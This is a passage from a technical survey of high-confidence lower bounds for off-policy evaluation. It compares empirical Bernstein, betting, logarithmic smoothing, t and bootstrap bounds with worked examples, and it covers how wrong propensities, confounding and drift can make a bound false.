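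SEA uses the same $\delta$ in every round, and its experiments ran for up to a million rounds. The safety theorem states that "at any time $t$" SEA avoids deploying a worse policy with probability at least $1-2\delta$, or 90% at the paper's setting of $\delta = 0.05$. The proof covers one round at a time and does not bound the chance of a bad switch over the whole run. It also treats the new policy as fixed, although SEA trains it on the same cases used for the bound. After the first switch, the logging policy depends on earlier rewards, so the cases are no longer independent.

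Jagerman and colleagues saw no bad deployments in their experiments, even from a version of SEA that compared the estimates without any confidence bounds. They concluded that the bound was loose, but the experiments were too easy to show whether the bounds provided protection, let alone whether they needed a correction for repeated looks at the data.

A confidence sequence would correct for the repeated looks at the data and the adaptive logging, but not for the reuse of training data. To correct for that too, SEA would have to freeze each candidate, test it only on later cases, and divide $\delta$ among the candidates.

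### Finding the best of several policies

*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) extends the method to a fixed list of $m$ candidate policies. Each policy has a two-sided confidence sequence with error probability $\delta/m$. The analyst drops a policy when its upper bound falls below another policy's lower bound, and stops when only one remains. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the procedure never drops the best policy, however often the analyst checks the bounds.

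If the best policy beats the second best by $\Delta$, the number of cases needed is at most on the order of

$$\frac{\ln m+\ln\ln(1/\Delta)}{\Delta^2}.$$

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the data required, but adding candidates increases it only slightly. This holds if $Q_t$ grows at most linearly in $t$, which is true when the logging probabilities never fall below some positive minimum.

In simulations with ten policies, Molitor compared the procedure with a fixed sample just large enough to identify the best policy 90% of the time at an assumed gap. When the true gap was 25% larger than assumed, the procedure stopped early and used about 20% fewer cases than planned on average. When the true gap was two to three times the assumed one, it used 60% to 80% fewer. Molitor uses the closed-form bound and prints it with the unnecessary square in the last term, so a corrected version might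 need slightly fewer cases.

Molitor also applied the procedure to a completed study of ways to reduce the sharing of misinformation among 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria. Each of the eight candidate policies assigned every user to the same treatment or to the control. The procedure dropped video training and one set of fact-checking tips after about 1,000 users, two more treatments by about 11,000 and the control at about 13,000. The three policies that remained were a nudge to consider accuracy, a set of tips from Facebook and a request that users make a pledge. The first two were the most effective treatments in the original study.

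The procedure assumes that each policy's value stays constant. Molitor notes that this assumption can fail if the population changes or if a treatment loses its effect as people get used to it.

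## How tight the bound is compared with alternatives

In the running example, the empirical Bernstein bound needs about 2,400 cases to show that the target policy's value exceeds 0.52, if the average weighted return is exactly 0.68. Most of those cases are needed because of the method. The table starts with the number needed for an efficient estimate with a normal approximation, then adds one source of extra cases at a time.

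| Method | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Efficient estimate, normal approximation | 180 |
| Plain weighting, normal approximation | 550 |
| Plain weighting, variance term of the empirical Bernstein bound | 1,500 |
| Plain weighting, full empirical Bernstein bound | 2,400 |

### The price of a guarantee

In a large log, the range term is negligible and the empirical Bernstein bound subtracts $\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}$ standard errors from the average. At 95% confidence, this is 2.72 standard errors, compared with 1.645 for a normal approximation. Since the standard error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, the empirical Bernstein bound needs $(2.72/1.645)^2$, or about 2.7, times as much data to subtract the same amount.

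Dividing $\delta$ between the average and the variance accounts for a small part of the 2.7-fold increase in data. Without the division, the multiplier would be 2.45, and the bound would need 2.2 times as much data. The rest comes from the exponential inequality, which overstates the tail of a normal distribution. The overstatement matters less at higher confidence, so the factor of 2.7 falls to 1.6 at 99.9% and to 1.3 when $\delta$ is one in a million.

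### Limits on every estimator

Li, Munos and Szepesvári derived a limit in 2015 for problems without contexts. They considered the worst case over reward distributions whose variances do not exceed given values $\sigma^2(a)$. Up to a constant factor, no estimator can have a mean squared error below the larger of

$$\frac1n\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2\sigma^2(a)}{\mu(a)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{S}\ \pi(S)^2\big(1-\mu(S)\big)^n,$$

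where $S$ is any set of actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The first quantity reflects noise in the rewards. A log holds about $n\mu(a)$ rewards for action $a$, so their average has a variance of about $\sigma^2(a)/(n\mu(a))$, and the target policy's value includes that average multiplied by $\pi(a)$. The second reflects actions missing from the log. With probability $(1-\mu(S))^n$ the log contains no action from $S$, and it would then look the same whether those actions always succeed or always fail.

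In the running example, the first quantity is $1.70/n$, while plain weighting has a variance of $5.21/n$. Averaging the rewards of A and B separately reaches the limit in large logs and can also give a guarantee. With 1,000 cases, exact binomial lower bounds for the two success probabilities, each at $\delta/2$, combine to give a bound of 0.587, compared with 0.406 from the empirical Bernstein inequality. The combined binomial bound needs about 400 cases to exceed 0.52.

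That approach stops working when contexts rarely repeat. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík showed in 2017 that without a reliable reward model, plain importance weighting and doubly robust estimates are already optimal up to constant factors in the worst case. For episodes, the corresponding limit contains the squared products of weights, so a better inequality can't make the bound tight when the logged episodes are long.

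### Betting with a fixed sample size

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed betting intervals that are valid at every sample size for the mean of bounded variables. The bet against each candidate value $v$ is the same as for confidence sequences, but the analyst fixes the stake $\lambda$ in advance and checks the skeptic's wealth only after the last case. As before, the lower bound is the smallest $v$ at which the wealth is below $1/\delta$, and the weighted returns need no upper limit.

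The stake $\lambda$ can be computed from the policies alone. Setting $\lambda=\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/(n\,\mathbb{E}[w^2])}$ gives a margin of 0.173 at 1,000 cases in the running example, compared with 0.274 for the empirical Bernstein bound and 0.186 for Bennett's inequality, even with the variance known. With this choice of $\lambda$, the lower bound exceeds 0.52 at about 1,170 cases.

A larger gain comes from betting on $w(R-v)$ instead of $wR-v$. Its expectation is also zero at the true value, because the weights average 1. This is a special case of the joint bet on returns and weights that Karampatziakis and colleagues use. The skeptic's wealth becomes

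$$K_n(v)=\prod_{i=1}^n\big(1+\lambda w_i(R_i-v)\big).$$

The skeptic now loses $9\lambda v$ when B fails, so the stake must stay below $1/(9v)$ and the analyst must know the largest weight. But having more or fewer B's in the log than expected no longer weakens the bet by itself. With the stake set to $\sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)/(n\,\mathbb{E}[w^2])}$, which allows for the largest possible variance of a reward, the bound is 0.573 at 1,000 cases, and it exceeds 0.52 after about 460 cases. The empirical Bernstein bound, which has the same guarantee, needs 2,400 cases to exceed 0.52.

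### Logarithmic smoothing

*Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* starts from the moments of the weighted returns. An empirical Bernstein bound penalizes the second moment, through the variance, and adds a range term to cover whatever the variance misses. The paper penalizes all the moments at once. Written for rewards instead of costs, its estimate is

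$$\hat V_\lambda=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\ln(1+\lambda X_i)}{\lambda} =\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(X_i-\frac{\lambda X_i^2}{2}+\frac{\lambda^2X_i^3}{3}-\cdots\right),$$

where the series holds when every $\lambda X_i$ is below 1. The logarithm leaves small returns almost unchanged and compresses large ones. In the earlier trial with 1,000 patients, setting $\lambda=1/\sqrt n$ turns a return of 5 into 4.6 and a return of 1,000 into 110.

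The proof of the bound takes three lines. For any $\lambda>0$ fixed in advance, the ratio $(1+\lambda X_i)/(1+\lambda V(\pi))$ has expectation 1. The product of these ratios over independent cases therefore also has expectation 1, and by Markov's inequality it exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Solving for the value gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\pi)\ge\frac1\lambda\left[\left(\delta\prod_{i=1}^n(1+\lambda X_i)\right)^{1/n}-1\right].$$

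A slightly looser version is $V(\pi)\ge\hat V_\lambda-\ln(1/\delta)/(\lambda n)$. Neither contains the range, and $\lambda$ is the only quantity to choose.

The bound is a betting bound in another form, because

$$\frac{1+\lambda X_i}{1+\lambda v}=1+\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda v}(X_i-v).$$

The right-hand side is the skeptic's multiplier with a stake of $\lambda/(1+\lambda v)$. Logarithmic smoothing therefore amounts to betting with a constant $\lambda$, but the analyst can compute the bound directly instead of searching over candidate values.

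The paper reaches this formula through a family of bounds that keep only the first $2L$ terms of the series. Stopping after an even number of terms is safe because the result never exceeds the logarithm. With $L=1$ the bound penalizes only the second moment:

$$V(\pi)\ge\bar Y-\frac\lambda2\,\overline{Y^2}-\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n}.$$

Here $Y_i$ can be any reduced version of the weighted return. Since $y-\lambda y^2/2$ is largest at $y=1/\lambda$, the best choice is to truncate the weighted return at $1/\lambda$. The full logarithm never decreases in $y$, so a bound that uses all the moments is best without truncation. The paper proves that this untruncated bound is at least as tight as the best second-moment bound with the same $\lambda$. It is also at least as tight as the bound for implicit exploration, which adds $\lambda/2$ to each propensity to keep weights small.

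### The comparison with empirical Bernstein

The argument that logarithmic smoothing beats the empirical Bernstein inequality is less complete. Choosing $\lambda$ to minimize the penalty in the second-moment bound gives a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,\overline{Y^2}\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The paper then treats the second moment as equal to the variance, which makes this margin smaller than the empirical Bernstein margin. But the proof requires a fixed $\lambda$, and the value that minimizes the margin depends on the data. Also, the second moment is close to the variance only when the weights are large.

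The choice of $\lambda$ makes a large difference in the earlier live trial with 100 successes in 100 cases. Logarithmic smoothing gives a bound of 0.675 with $\lambda=1/\sqrt n=0.1$, the setting in the paper's evaluation experiments. A very large $\lambda$ would have given 0.970, the best possible result for this record. The empirical Bernstein inequality gives 0.913. An analyst who is unsure of the right $\lambda$ can average the products of ratios over several values of $\lambda$ chosen in advance and compare the average with $1/\delta$, since the average also has expectation 1.

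When the policies differ substantially, $1/\sqrt n$ works well. In the running example, it gives a lower bound of 0.514 with 1,000 cases and 0.20 with 100 cases, while the empirical Bernstein bound with 100 cases is below zero. In the patient trial, if no high-risk patient happens to receive the treatment, its margin is about 0.16, compared with 0.21 for truncation at 5.

The experiments use bandit logs made from classification datasets. For *kropt*, a dataset with 18 classes, the logging policy favours wrong labels for some classes and the target policy usually picks the right label. The table gives the distance between the bound and the true value as a share of the true value. A figure of 1.000 means the bound is zero.

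| Cases | Self-normalized, Efron–Stein | Truncated empirical Bernstein | Implicit exploration | Second moment | Logarithmic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.373 | 0.364 | 0.362 |
| 2,048 | 0.649 | 0.441 | 0.171 | 0.197 | 0.159 |
| 16,384 | 0.257 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.049 | 0.035 |

Logarithmic smoothing with 2,048 cases gave a bound nearly as tight as truncated empirical Bernstein with 16,384. It was only slightly tighter than implicit exploration. The ranking was similar across about 500 combinations of datasets, noise levels and policies, so most of the gain seems to come from avoiding the range term, which all three of the newer bounds do.

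For selecting among policies, the analyst only needs the highest $\hat V_\lambda$, because the term $\ln(1/\delta)/(\lambda n)$ is the same for all of them. With $m$ candidates and probability at least $1-\delta$, the selected policy's value falls short of the best by at most

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(wR)^2}{1+\lambda wR}\right]+\frac{2\ln(2m/\delta)}{\lambda n},$$

where the expectation uses the weights of the best policy. Good coverage of that policy is therefore enough, as in the argument of Jin and colleagues.

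The paper tested policy selection in 110 scenarios, each with four candidates: the logging policy, a nearly ideal policy and two policies learned from the log. Choosing by plain or self-normalized estimates sometimes led to a policy worse than the logging policy. Choosing by a lower bound never did, and among the lower bounds, logarithmic smoothing led to the best policy most often.

The same paper extends the method to learning with a PAC-Bayes bound. Over 200 scenarios, the learned policies achieved on average 37% of the possible improvement over the logging policy, and the bound guaranteed 26%. The method requires non-negative rewards, so it does not cover doubly robust estimates, whose terms can be negative. The paper leaves that extension open.

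### Self-normalized weighting

Self-normalized weighting removes most of the error that comes from having too many or too few B's in the log. The estimate is a ratio:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_iw_iR_i}{\sum_iw_i}.$$

The ratio estimator's variance in the running example is about $1.71/n$ for large logs, close to the limit of $1.70/n$. But the estimator is biased and is not an average of independent terms, so the empirical Bernstein inequality does not apply to it directly.

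Kuzborskij and colleagues bound the ratio with a method based on the Efron–Stein inequality, which limits the variance of a function by measuring how much it changes when one input is replaced. Let $s_k$ be the $k$th case's share of the total weight, and $s_k'$ its share after a fresh draw of its action in the same context. They define

$$A=\sum_k\mathbb{E}\big[(s_k+s_k')^2\mid \text{contexts and the first }k\text{ weights}\big]$$

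and write $U$ for its expectation given the contexts. For any $x\ge2$, with probability at least $1-2e^{-x}$,

$$V(\pi)\ge B\,\big(\hat V_{\text{SN}}-\epsilon\big)-\sqrt{\frac{x}{2n}},$$

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{2(A+U)\left(x+\tfrac12\ln\Big(1+\frac AU\Big)\right)},$$

where a negative value of $\hat V_{\text{SN}}-\epsilon$ counts as zero.

The bound allows for three errors separately. The margin $\epsilon$ covers the random choice of actions, $\sqrt{x/(2n)}$ covers the random contexts, and the factor $B$ covers the bias. This factor is at most 1 and is smaller when a single case can supply a large share of the total weight. The analyst estimates $A$, $U$ and $B$ by simulating new actions from the logging policy. This requires the policy's probabilities for every action in every logged context, not only for the logged actions. The bound needs no truncation threshold.

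The theorem also assumes that exactly one action succeeds in each context, as in classification. An early version treated bias incorrectly, and the corrected proof makes this assumption.

The running example violates the assumption because its two success probabilities add up to 1.2. Putting its numbers into the formula anyway gives about 0.09 at 1,000 cases and 0.49 at 10,000, well below the empirical Bernstein bounds of 0.406 and 0.610. These values are low because $A$, which is about $18/n$ here, contains only the weights, so the bound does not benefit from the low variance that makes the estimate attractive.

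Kuzborskij and colleagues nevertheless found their bound considerably tighter than an empirical Bernstein baseline at error probabilities of 10% or less. Their test used 10,000 simulated cases with an effective sample size of 655. The results for *kropt* point the other way, probably because the baselines differ. Kuzborskij and colleagues' baseline subtracts an allowance for the bias from smoothing the weights, even though this bias only lowers the estimate when rewards are non-negative. It also subtracts a separate allowance for random contexts, which the ordinary inequality already covers when cases are independent.

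Their selection experiments give stronger support for using a lower bound at all. On eight real datasets, selecting policies by the Efron–Stein bound gave an average reward of 0.90 or 0.91, while selecting by doubly robust estimates gave averages from 0.21 to 0.91.

Betting on $w(R-v)$ provides the benefit of self-normalization with a guarantee. The self-normalized estimate is the value of $v$ at which the terms $w_i(R_i-v)$ sum to zero, and these are also the terms used in the bet to test each candidate value.

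### Student's t

The familiar approximate bound treats the average weighted return as normally distributed:

$$V(\pi)\gtrsim\bar X-t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$ is a quantile of Student's t distribution, about 1.66 with 100 cases and 1.65 with 1,000. It has no range term. Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, prefer it to the Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities because it is tighter. They caution that weighted returns often have heavy upper tails, which can make the normal approximation invalid in small samples.

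Whether this is dangerous depends on the direction of the tail. When a log contains too many successes on B, the average is too high, but so is the sample standard deviation, which widens the margin. With 100 cases in the running example, the t bound exceeds the true value only if the log has at least 13 successes on B, when 7 are expected.

Recording the same outcomes as costs reverses the effect. If a failure earns −1 and a success 0, the rare large returns are failures on B. A log with too few of them has an average that is too high and a standard deviation that is too low. With 100 cases, the "95%" bound is false whenever the log contains no failure on B, or only one. These are the actual error rates:

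| Rewards | 100 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for failure, 1 for success | 2% | 4% |
| −1 for failure, 0 for success | 19% | 8% |

Adding 1 to the rewards before weighting them, then subtracting 1 from the resulting bound, restores the lower error rates. The self-normalized estimate has the same weakness as negative rewards, because $w(R-V)$ is most negative for failures on B. A lower bound built around this estimate with a normal approximation exceeds the policy's true value in about 12% of logs with 100 cases and 6% of logs with 1,000.

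For non-negative returns from long episodes, a t bound can be very conservative. With 100,000 of the earlier five-step episodes, the log contains one sequence of five B's on average. The bound exceeds the policy's true value only if the log contains at least five, which happens in fewer than one log in 200.

The next table compares the methods in the running example at 95% confidence, assuming an average log. Logarithmic smoothing uses $\lambda=1/\sqrt n$.

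| Method | Guaranteed | Bound, 100 cases | Bound, 1,000 cases | Bound, 10,000 cases | Cases needed to beat 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Bernstein | Yes | −0.72 | 0.406 | 0.610 | 2,400 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | Yes | 0.20 | 0.514 | 0.625 | 1,090 |
| Bet on $w(R-v)$ | Yes | 0.34 | 0.573 | 0.647 | 460 |
| Student's t, plain weighting | No | 0.30 | 0.561 | 0.642 | 550 |
| Normal, self-normalized | No | 0.46 | 0.612 | 0.659 | 180 |

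The guaranteed betting method gives higher bounds than the t approximation because it uses the weights as well as the weighted returns, so approximate methods are not always tighter.

Saito and Nomura use the t bound to search for settings of a learning algorithm. In their simulation, a standard search tried 1,000 settings and compared the resulting policies on 1,000 validation cases. The estimates kept rising, but when the logging policy was already nearly optimal, the selected policy was substantially worse than the logging policy. To address this, they replace the estimate with the t bound and mix each new policy with the logging policy, more strongly when the logging policy seems hard to improve on. In a test with a nearly optimal logging policy, the bound improved the result by 1.6% and the mixing by 23.6%. The bound does not correct for comparing 1,000 policies, so it can guide the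 search but does not guarantee the selected policy's value.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates sampling error by drawing new datasets from the log, each with $n$ cases picked at random with replacement. The analyst estimates the policy's value on each dataset and uses the fifth percentile of these estimates as an approximate 95% lower bound. The method works with any estimator, including self-normalized ones. A refinement called BCa adjusts the percentile for bias and skewness.

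*Bootstrapping with Models* explains that the bootstrap is designed for an error rate of $\delta$ but doesn't guarantee it with finite data. Resampling can't produce an outcome that the log lacks, so if all 100 of 100 live trials succeed, every resampled average is 1, and so is the bound. The direction of the tail also matters. The paper reports that bootstrapped weighted returns gave overconfident bounds in preliminary tests until returns were rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

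According to the paper, Thomas and colleagues found that bootstrapping weighted returns required about a tenth as much data as guaranteed bounds. The paper proposes two methods meant to reduce this further by learning a model of how actions change the state of the environment. The first fits a new model to each resampled dataset and simulates the target policy in it. The second uses a weighted doubly robust estimate, which combines a model with self-normalized per-decision weights.

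On Mountain Car with 100 steps, both methods gave higher bounds than weighting alone once the log was large enough, and their error rates were well below 5%. The bounds were conservative partly because the model kept the car in place after any action that the log had not recorded in the car's current state. With only two episodes, all the methods could exceed the permitted error rate.

The second test used a simulated vehicle that had to avoid cliffs, with 100 repetitions for each log size. That is too few to measure a 5% error rate precisely, since the standard error is about two percentage points. When the model could represent the true motion, both simulation alone and the weighted doubly robust method did well. With an unsuitable model, simulation alone converged to a bound that was too low. It could equally have converged to one that was too high, and more data would not have corrected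 either error. The weighted doubly robust method overcame the bad model given enough data, but with little data it did worse than weighting without a model.

The paper derives a limit on the model's bias,

$$|\hat V-V(\pi)|\le2\sqrt2\,T\,r_{\max}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[w\ln\frac{p(H)}{\hat p(H)}\right]},$$

where $H$ is an episode, $p$ and $\hat p$ are its probabilities under the target policy in the real environment and in the model, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The factor $T\,r_{\max}$, the largest possible return, makes this too loose to subtract from a bound. The formula is more useful as advice for checking a model: errors on held-out data should be weighted by how often the target policy would encounter them.

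Self-normalization causes a different bias in small logs. With one episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is the logged return, whose expectation is the logging policy's value. Small logs therefore bias the estimate towards that value, so a bound for a policy worse than the logging policy tends to be too high. According to the paper, this is harmless when deciding whether to replace the logging policy, because the bound should still fall below the logging policy's value. The bias is harmful if the required value is lower than the logging policy's value.

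Kuzborskij and colleagues found a similar problem with an approximate method called empirical likelihood, which reweights the logged cases and takes the lowest value still consistent with them. Its bounds were close to the true value on average but varied widely, and when $\delta$ was small they exceeded the true value more often than permitted.

### Bounds from value functions

For long episodes, a tighter inequality helps little because the weights multiply. Bounds built on value functions avoid the product by assuming more about the environment. A value function $Q(s,a)$ gives the expected total of current and future rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the target policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that the value now equals the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. For a candidate $Q$ and a logged step from $s$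 to $s'$, the Bellman residual is

$$e_Q=R+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),$$

where $\gamma\le1$ discounts later rewards. For the true value function, the residual averages zero after every state and action.

*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* tests this condition by comparing pairs of logged steps. It uses

$$L(Q)=\mathbb{E}\big[e_Q\,k\big((s,a),(\tilde s,\tilde a)\big)\,\tilde e_Q\big],$$

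where the tilde marks a second, independent step and the kernel $k$ is larger when the two states and actions are similar. If $Q$ is systematically wrong in some region, residuals there tend to have the same sign, and their products make $L(Q)$ positive. For a suitable kernel, $L(Q)$ is zero only if the residuals average zero wherever the log has data.

The analyst estimates $L(Q)$ from the log and uses a concentration inequality to find a threshold that the estimate for the true value function stays below with probability at least $1-\delta$. The lower bound, which doesn't require propensities, is the smallest initial value among all candidate value functions in a chosen class whose estimates are below this threshold.

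The log now needs to cover individual states and actions rather than whole sequences. In the earlier example of episodes with ten independent choices, the second moment of the weights is 8.11 for one choice, compared with 1.2 billion for the whole sequence. With linear value functions, the log may need to cover even less. Amortila and colleagues (2026) study measures of coverage that depend on the model's features rather than on every state and action.

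The guarantee requires the chosen class to contain the true value function, and the recorded state to include everything from the past that affects the future. Suppose an episode has two steps, and B's success probability falls from 0.7 to 0.1 if the previous action was also B. If the recorded state omits the previous action, the log shows B succeeding 64% of the time at the second step, because the logging policy rarely picks B twice. A value function estimated from this state converges to an average reward of 0.65 for the target policy. The true value is 0.44, so with a large enough log the lower bound would almost always exceed it. Weighting whole episodes would still estimate the value correctly.

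### Choosing a method

For one-step decisions with known propensities and rewards between 0 and 1, the bet on $w(R-v)$ is a good default if the analyst knows the largest weight. Logarithmic smoothing suits logs where that weight is unknown or very large, including logs of episodes with a few steps. The empirical Bernstein inequality is still convenient for doubly robust terms with a known range, and its formula makes it easy to plan how much data to log.

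*Bootstrapping with Models* recommends guaranteed bounds when safety must be certain and there is enough data. For approximate bounds, it recommends the weighted doubly robust bootstrap when the model's quality is unknown. It recommends simulation with a learned model in two other cases, although the result then depends on the model being right. The first is when the target policy is deterministic, because an episode gets zero weight if even one logged action differs from the target policy's, and few long episodes may remain. The second is when nobody recorded how the logging policy chose its actions, as with a doctor's past treatment decisions, because the analyst cannot compute the weights.

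## Assumptions whose failure makes the bound false

A 95% lower bound accounts for chance variation in the log, such as more successes on B than usual, but not for systematic errors in the data. Chance variation averages out as cases accumulate, while a systematic error shifts the average itself. The bound then converges to the wrong value, and a longer log or a tighter inequality only brings it closer to that value.

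### Wrong propensities

Suppose the log in the running example records B's propensity as 0.08 when it was 0.10, and A's as 0.92 when it was 0.90. This can happen if the software logs the probabilities and a later step changes them before the random draw. Each success on B then counts as 11.25 instead of 9, and the expected average rises from 0.68 to 0.836.

With 1,000 cases, the expected bound is 0.494, still below the true value of 0.68. It passes the true value at about 3,600 cases. With 10,000 cases it is about 0.75, and roughly 99 logs in 100 give a false bound. The opposite mistake, recording 0.12 instead of 0.10, does not make a lower bound false, because it lowers the expected average to 0.576.

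The error shows up in the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is about 1.22 here. With 10,000 cases, that is nearly seven standard errors too high. With 1,000 cases, it is only about two, but the bound is still true at that size.

Propensity errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average weight. Suppose visitors fall into two groups of equal size, and B's true propensity is 0.10 in both. The log records 0.08 in the first group and 0.134 in the second, so the average weight is almost exactly 1. If B succeeds 90% of the time in the first group and 50% in the second, the target policy's value is still 0.68, but the expected average is 0.725. The lower bound rises above the true value at about 27,000 cases.

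An analyst can catch this in two ways. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) notes that correctly logged propensities give an expected weight of 1 for any new policy, so the analyst can repeat the check with policies other than the target. For a policy that always picks B in the first group and A in the second, the average weight is about 1.14. *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments via Martingale AIPW/DML with Logged Propensities* (2026) sorts the entries into bins by recorded propensity and compares each bin's average propensity with the share of its entries in which the action occurred. With 10,000 cases, the bin at 0.08 should contain about 400 B's but contains about 500.

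The analyst can correct the bound if the error in the recorded propensities has a known limit. Suppose every recorded propensity is at least 80% of the true one. Then every recorded weight is at most 1.25 times the true weight, and if rewards are non-negative, dividing the bound by 1.25 makes it valid again. This lowers the bound from 0.75 to about 0.60, slightly below the 0.610 that correct propensities would have given.

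### Estimated propensities

Logs often omit the propensities, so the analyst estimates them from how often each action occurs. Even in the running example, where B's propensity is the same for everyone, estimating it from 1,000 separate cases gives 0.08 or less about one time in fifty. The inequality does not account for this error. Estimating the propensities from the same log used to compute the bound also makes the weighted returns depend on one another.

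In the contextual setting, a worse problem arises if the propensity estimates omit a variable that influenced the logged actions. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) proves that the average-weight check cannot detect this. When the estimated propensities match the overall action frequencies, the expected weight is 1 for every target policy, however wrong the propensities are for individual users.

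Their example has two kinds of user and two items to recommend. The first item always succeeds with one kind of user and never with the other, while the second succeeds 70% of the time with both. The logging policy chooses items based on the kind of user, which the analyst does not observe. If the two kinds are equally common and the logging policy picks the better item for each user 90% of the time, each item makes up half of the log, so the analyst estimates both propensities as 0.5.

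The policy that always recommends the first item has a true value of 0.5, but its expected estimate is 0.9 because the logging policy mostly showed that item to users who like it. With only 1,000 cases, the empirical Bernstein lower bound is about 0.80. In simulations with two million cases, Jeunen and London found that choosing an item by its estimate gave the wrong item unless the logging policy was close to random.

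### Missing overlap

When returns are non-negative, a logging policy that never takes some action can make the truncated bound looser but not false, as Thomas and colleagues show in an appendix.

When rewards are negative, actions missing from the log raise the expected estimate instead of lowering it. With −1 for failure and 0 for success, the target policy's value is −0.32, but a log that contains only A gives an expected weighted return of −0.05. With 1,000 cases, the computed lower bound is about −0.055, which is above the policy's true value. Shifting the rewards so that none is negative fixes this, as it did for truncation.

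A reward model can also make the bound false, because a doubly robust estimate uses the model's prediction for B and relies on logged instances of B to correct it. If the model predicts 0.9 for B and the log contains only A, the expected estimate is 0.86. The variance is tiny, so with 1,000 cases the bound is about 0.855, far above the true value of 0.68. Setting the prediction to the lowest possible reward wherever the logging policy never takes the action keeps the bound valid.

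In these examples the average weight is 0.1, which shows that 90% of the target policy's choices are missing from the log. Smaller gaps are harder to detect. If the logging policy never treats high-risk patients, who are one in a thousand, a policy that treats everyone has an expected average weight of 0.999. An analyst who has the logging policy's probabilities can find such gaps by comparing the two policies directly.

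### Unrecorded causes of both action and outcome

If a doctor gives a drug mainly to patients who look likely to recover, based on signs the doctor doesn't record, the drug looks better in the log than it is. An unrecorded factor that influences both the action and the outcome is called an unobserved confounder. In the recommender example, the kind of user was an unobserved confounder.

An analyst cannot tell from the log alone whether there is a hidden confounder, because the same records could arise with or without one. Good logging prevents the problem. If a computer chose the actions at random and recorded the probabilities it used, the importance weights are correct even if the log omits some of the information used to set those probabilities.

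Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, ask how strong a confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. They measure its strength by a number $\Gamma\ge1$ that limits how much it can change the odds of one action against another. For any recorded history $s$, any two actions $a$ and $a'$, and any two values $u$ and $u'$ of the confounder,

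$$\frac{\mu(a\mid s,u)\,/\,\mu(a'\mid s,u)}{\mu(a\mid s,u')\,/\,\mu(a'\mid s,u')}\le\Gamma.$$

At $\Gamma=1$ the confounder has no influence on the actions.

Over several decisions, even weak confounding can severely bias the estimate. In one of their examples, half of the patients will recover and half will not, whatever the treatment, so every policy has a value of 0.5. Doctors treat the patients who will recover slightly more often. At $\Gamma=2$, they treat these patients 59% of the time at each decision and the others 41%. With unlimited data, the estimated value of always treating is 0.59 for one decision, 0.85 for five and 0.97 for ten. The estimate rises because a patient treated at all ten decisions, for example, was almost certainly going to recover anyway.

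Namkoong and colleagues therefore focus on problems in which only one decision is confounded. The estimated propensity for that decision can be wrong by at most a factor of $\Gamma$, so when returns are non-negative, the simplest way to keep the bound valid is to divide it by $\Gamma$. In the running example, $\Gamma=2$ would lower the 10,000-case bound from 0.610 to 0.305.

They also derive a tighter limit from a closer look at what is unknown. The log already shows how patients who received B fared on B. Only the patients who received A might have fared differently on B, and their odds of success can be lower by at most a factor of $\Gamma$. In the running example with $\Gamma=2$, the worst case for these patients is a success probability of 0.538 on B instead of 0.7. They make up 90% of the log, so B's overall success probability is at least

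$$0.1\times0.7+0.9\times0.538=0.555.$$

The same argument gives a lower bound of 0.483 for A, and therefore 0.547 for the target policy. Dividing 0.68 by two would give only 0.34. Neither 0.547 nor 0.34 allows for sampling error.

The design sensitivity is the value of $\Gamma$ at which the limit crosses a required value. For a required value of 0.52, it is about 1.3 if the analyst divides by $\Gamma$ and about 2.3 with the tighter limit. Someone who knows how the doctors decided has to judge whether a confounder that strong is plausible.

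Namkoong and colleagues tested the method on simulated sepsis, a severe infection that leads to organ failure. Emergency patients often have no earlier hospital record, so conditions such as undiagnosed heart failure can influence the first decision about antibiotics without appearing in the data. The paper assumes that the care team follows standard protocols after that decision. In data generated with $\Gamma=5$, the tighter limits separated a policy that gives antibiotics at the start from one that does not, up to a design sensitivity of 5.6, compared with 1.75 for the simple correction. The tighter limits become exact only as the data grow, so they lack the finite-sample guarantee of an empirical Bernstein bound. Poor overlap also made estimation difficult beyond about ten decisions.

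*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) develops bounds of a similar kind for decisions that continue indefinitely.

### Change over time

Even with a perfect log, the bound can be false for the policy's current value if success probabilities changed during logging. Suppose B's success probability fell steadily from 0.8 to 0.6 while 10,000 cases were logged. The target policy's average value over the log is 0.68, so the expected bound of 0.610 holds for that average. By the end of the log, though, the policy's value has fallen to 0.59, which is below the bound.

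Comparing the average weighted returns of the log's two halves is a weak test for drift. The expected difference is 0.09, only about two standard errors, so the noise added by importance weighting can mask a drift large enough to make the bound wrong about the policy's current value.

In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) measured how often drift leads to bad deployments in a simulated recommender system where users' interests followed a seasonal cycle. They compared an algorithm that assumed nothing changed with SPIN, which forecast each policy's future value. Neither was supposed to replace the existing policy with a worse one more than 5% of the time. The table shows how often each did so, in percent.

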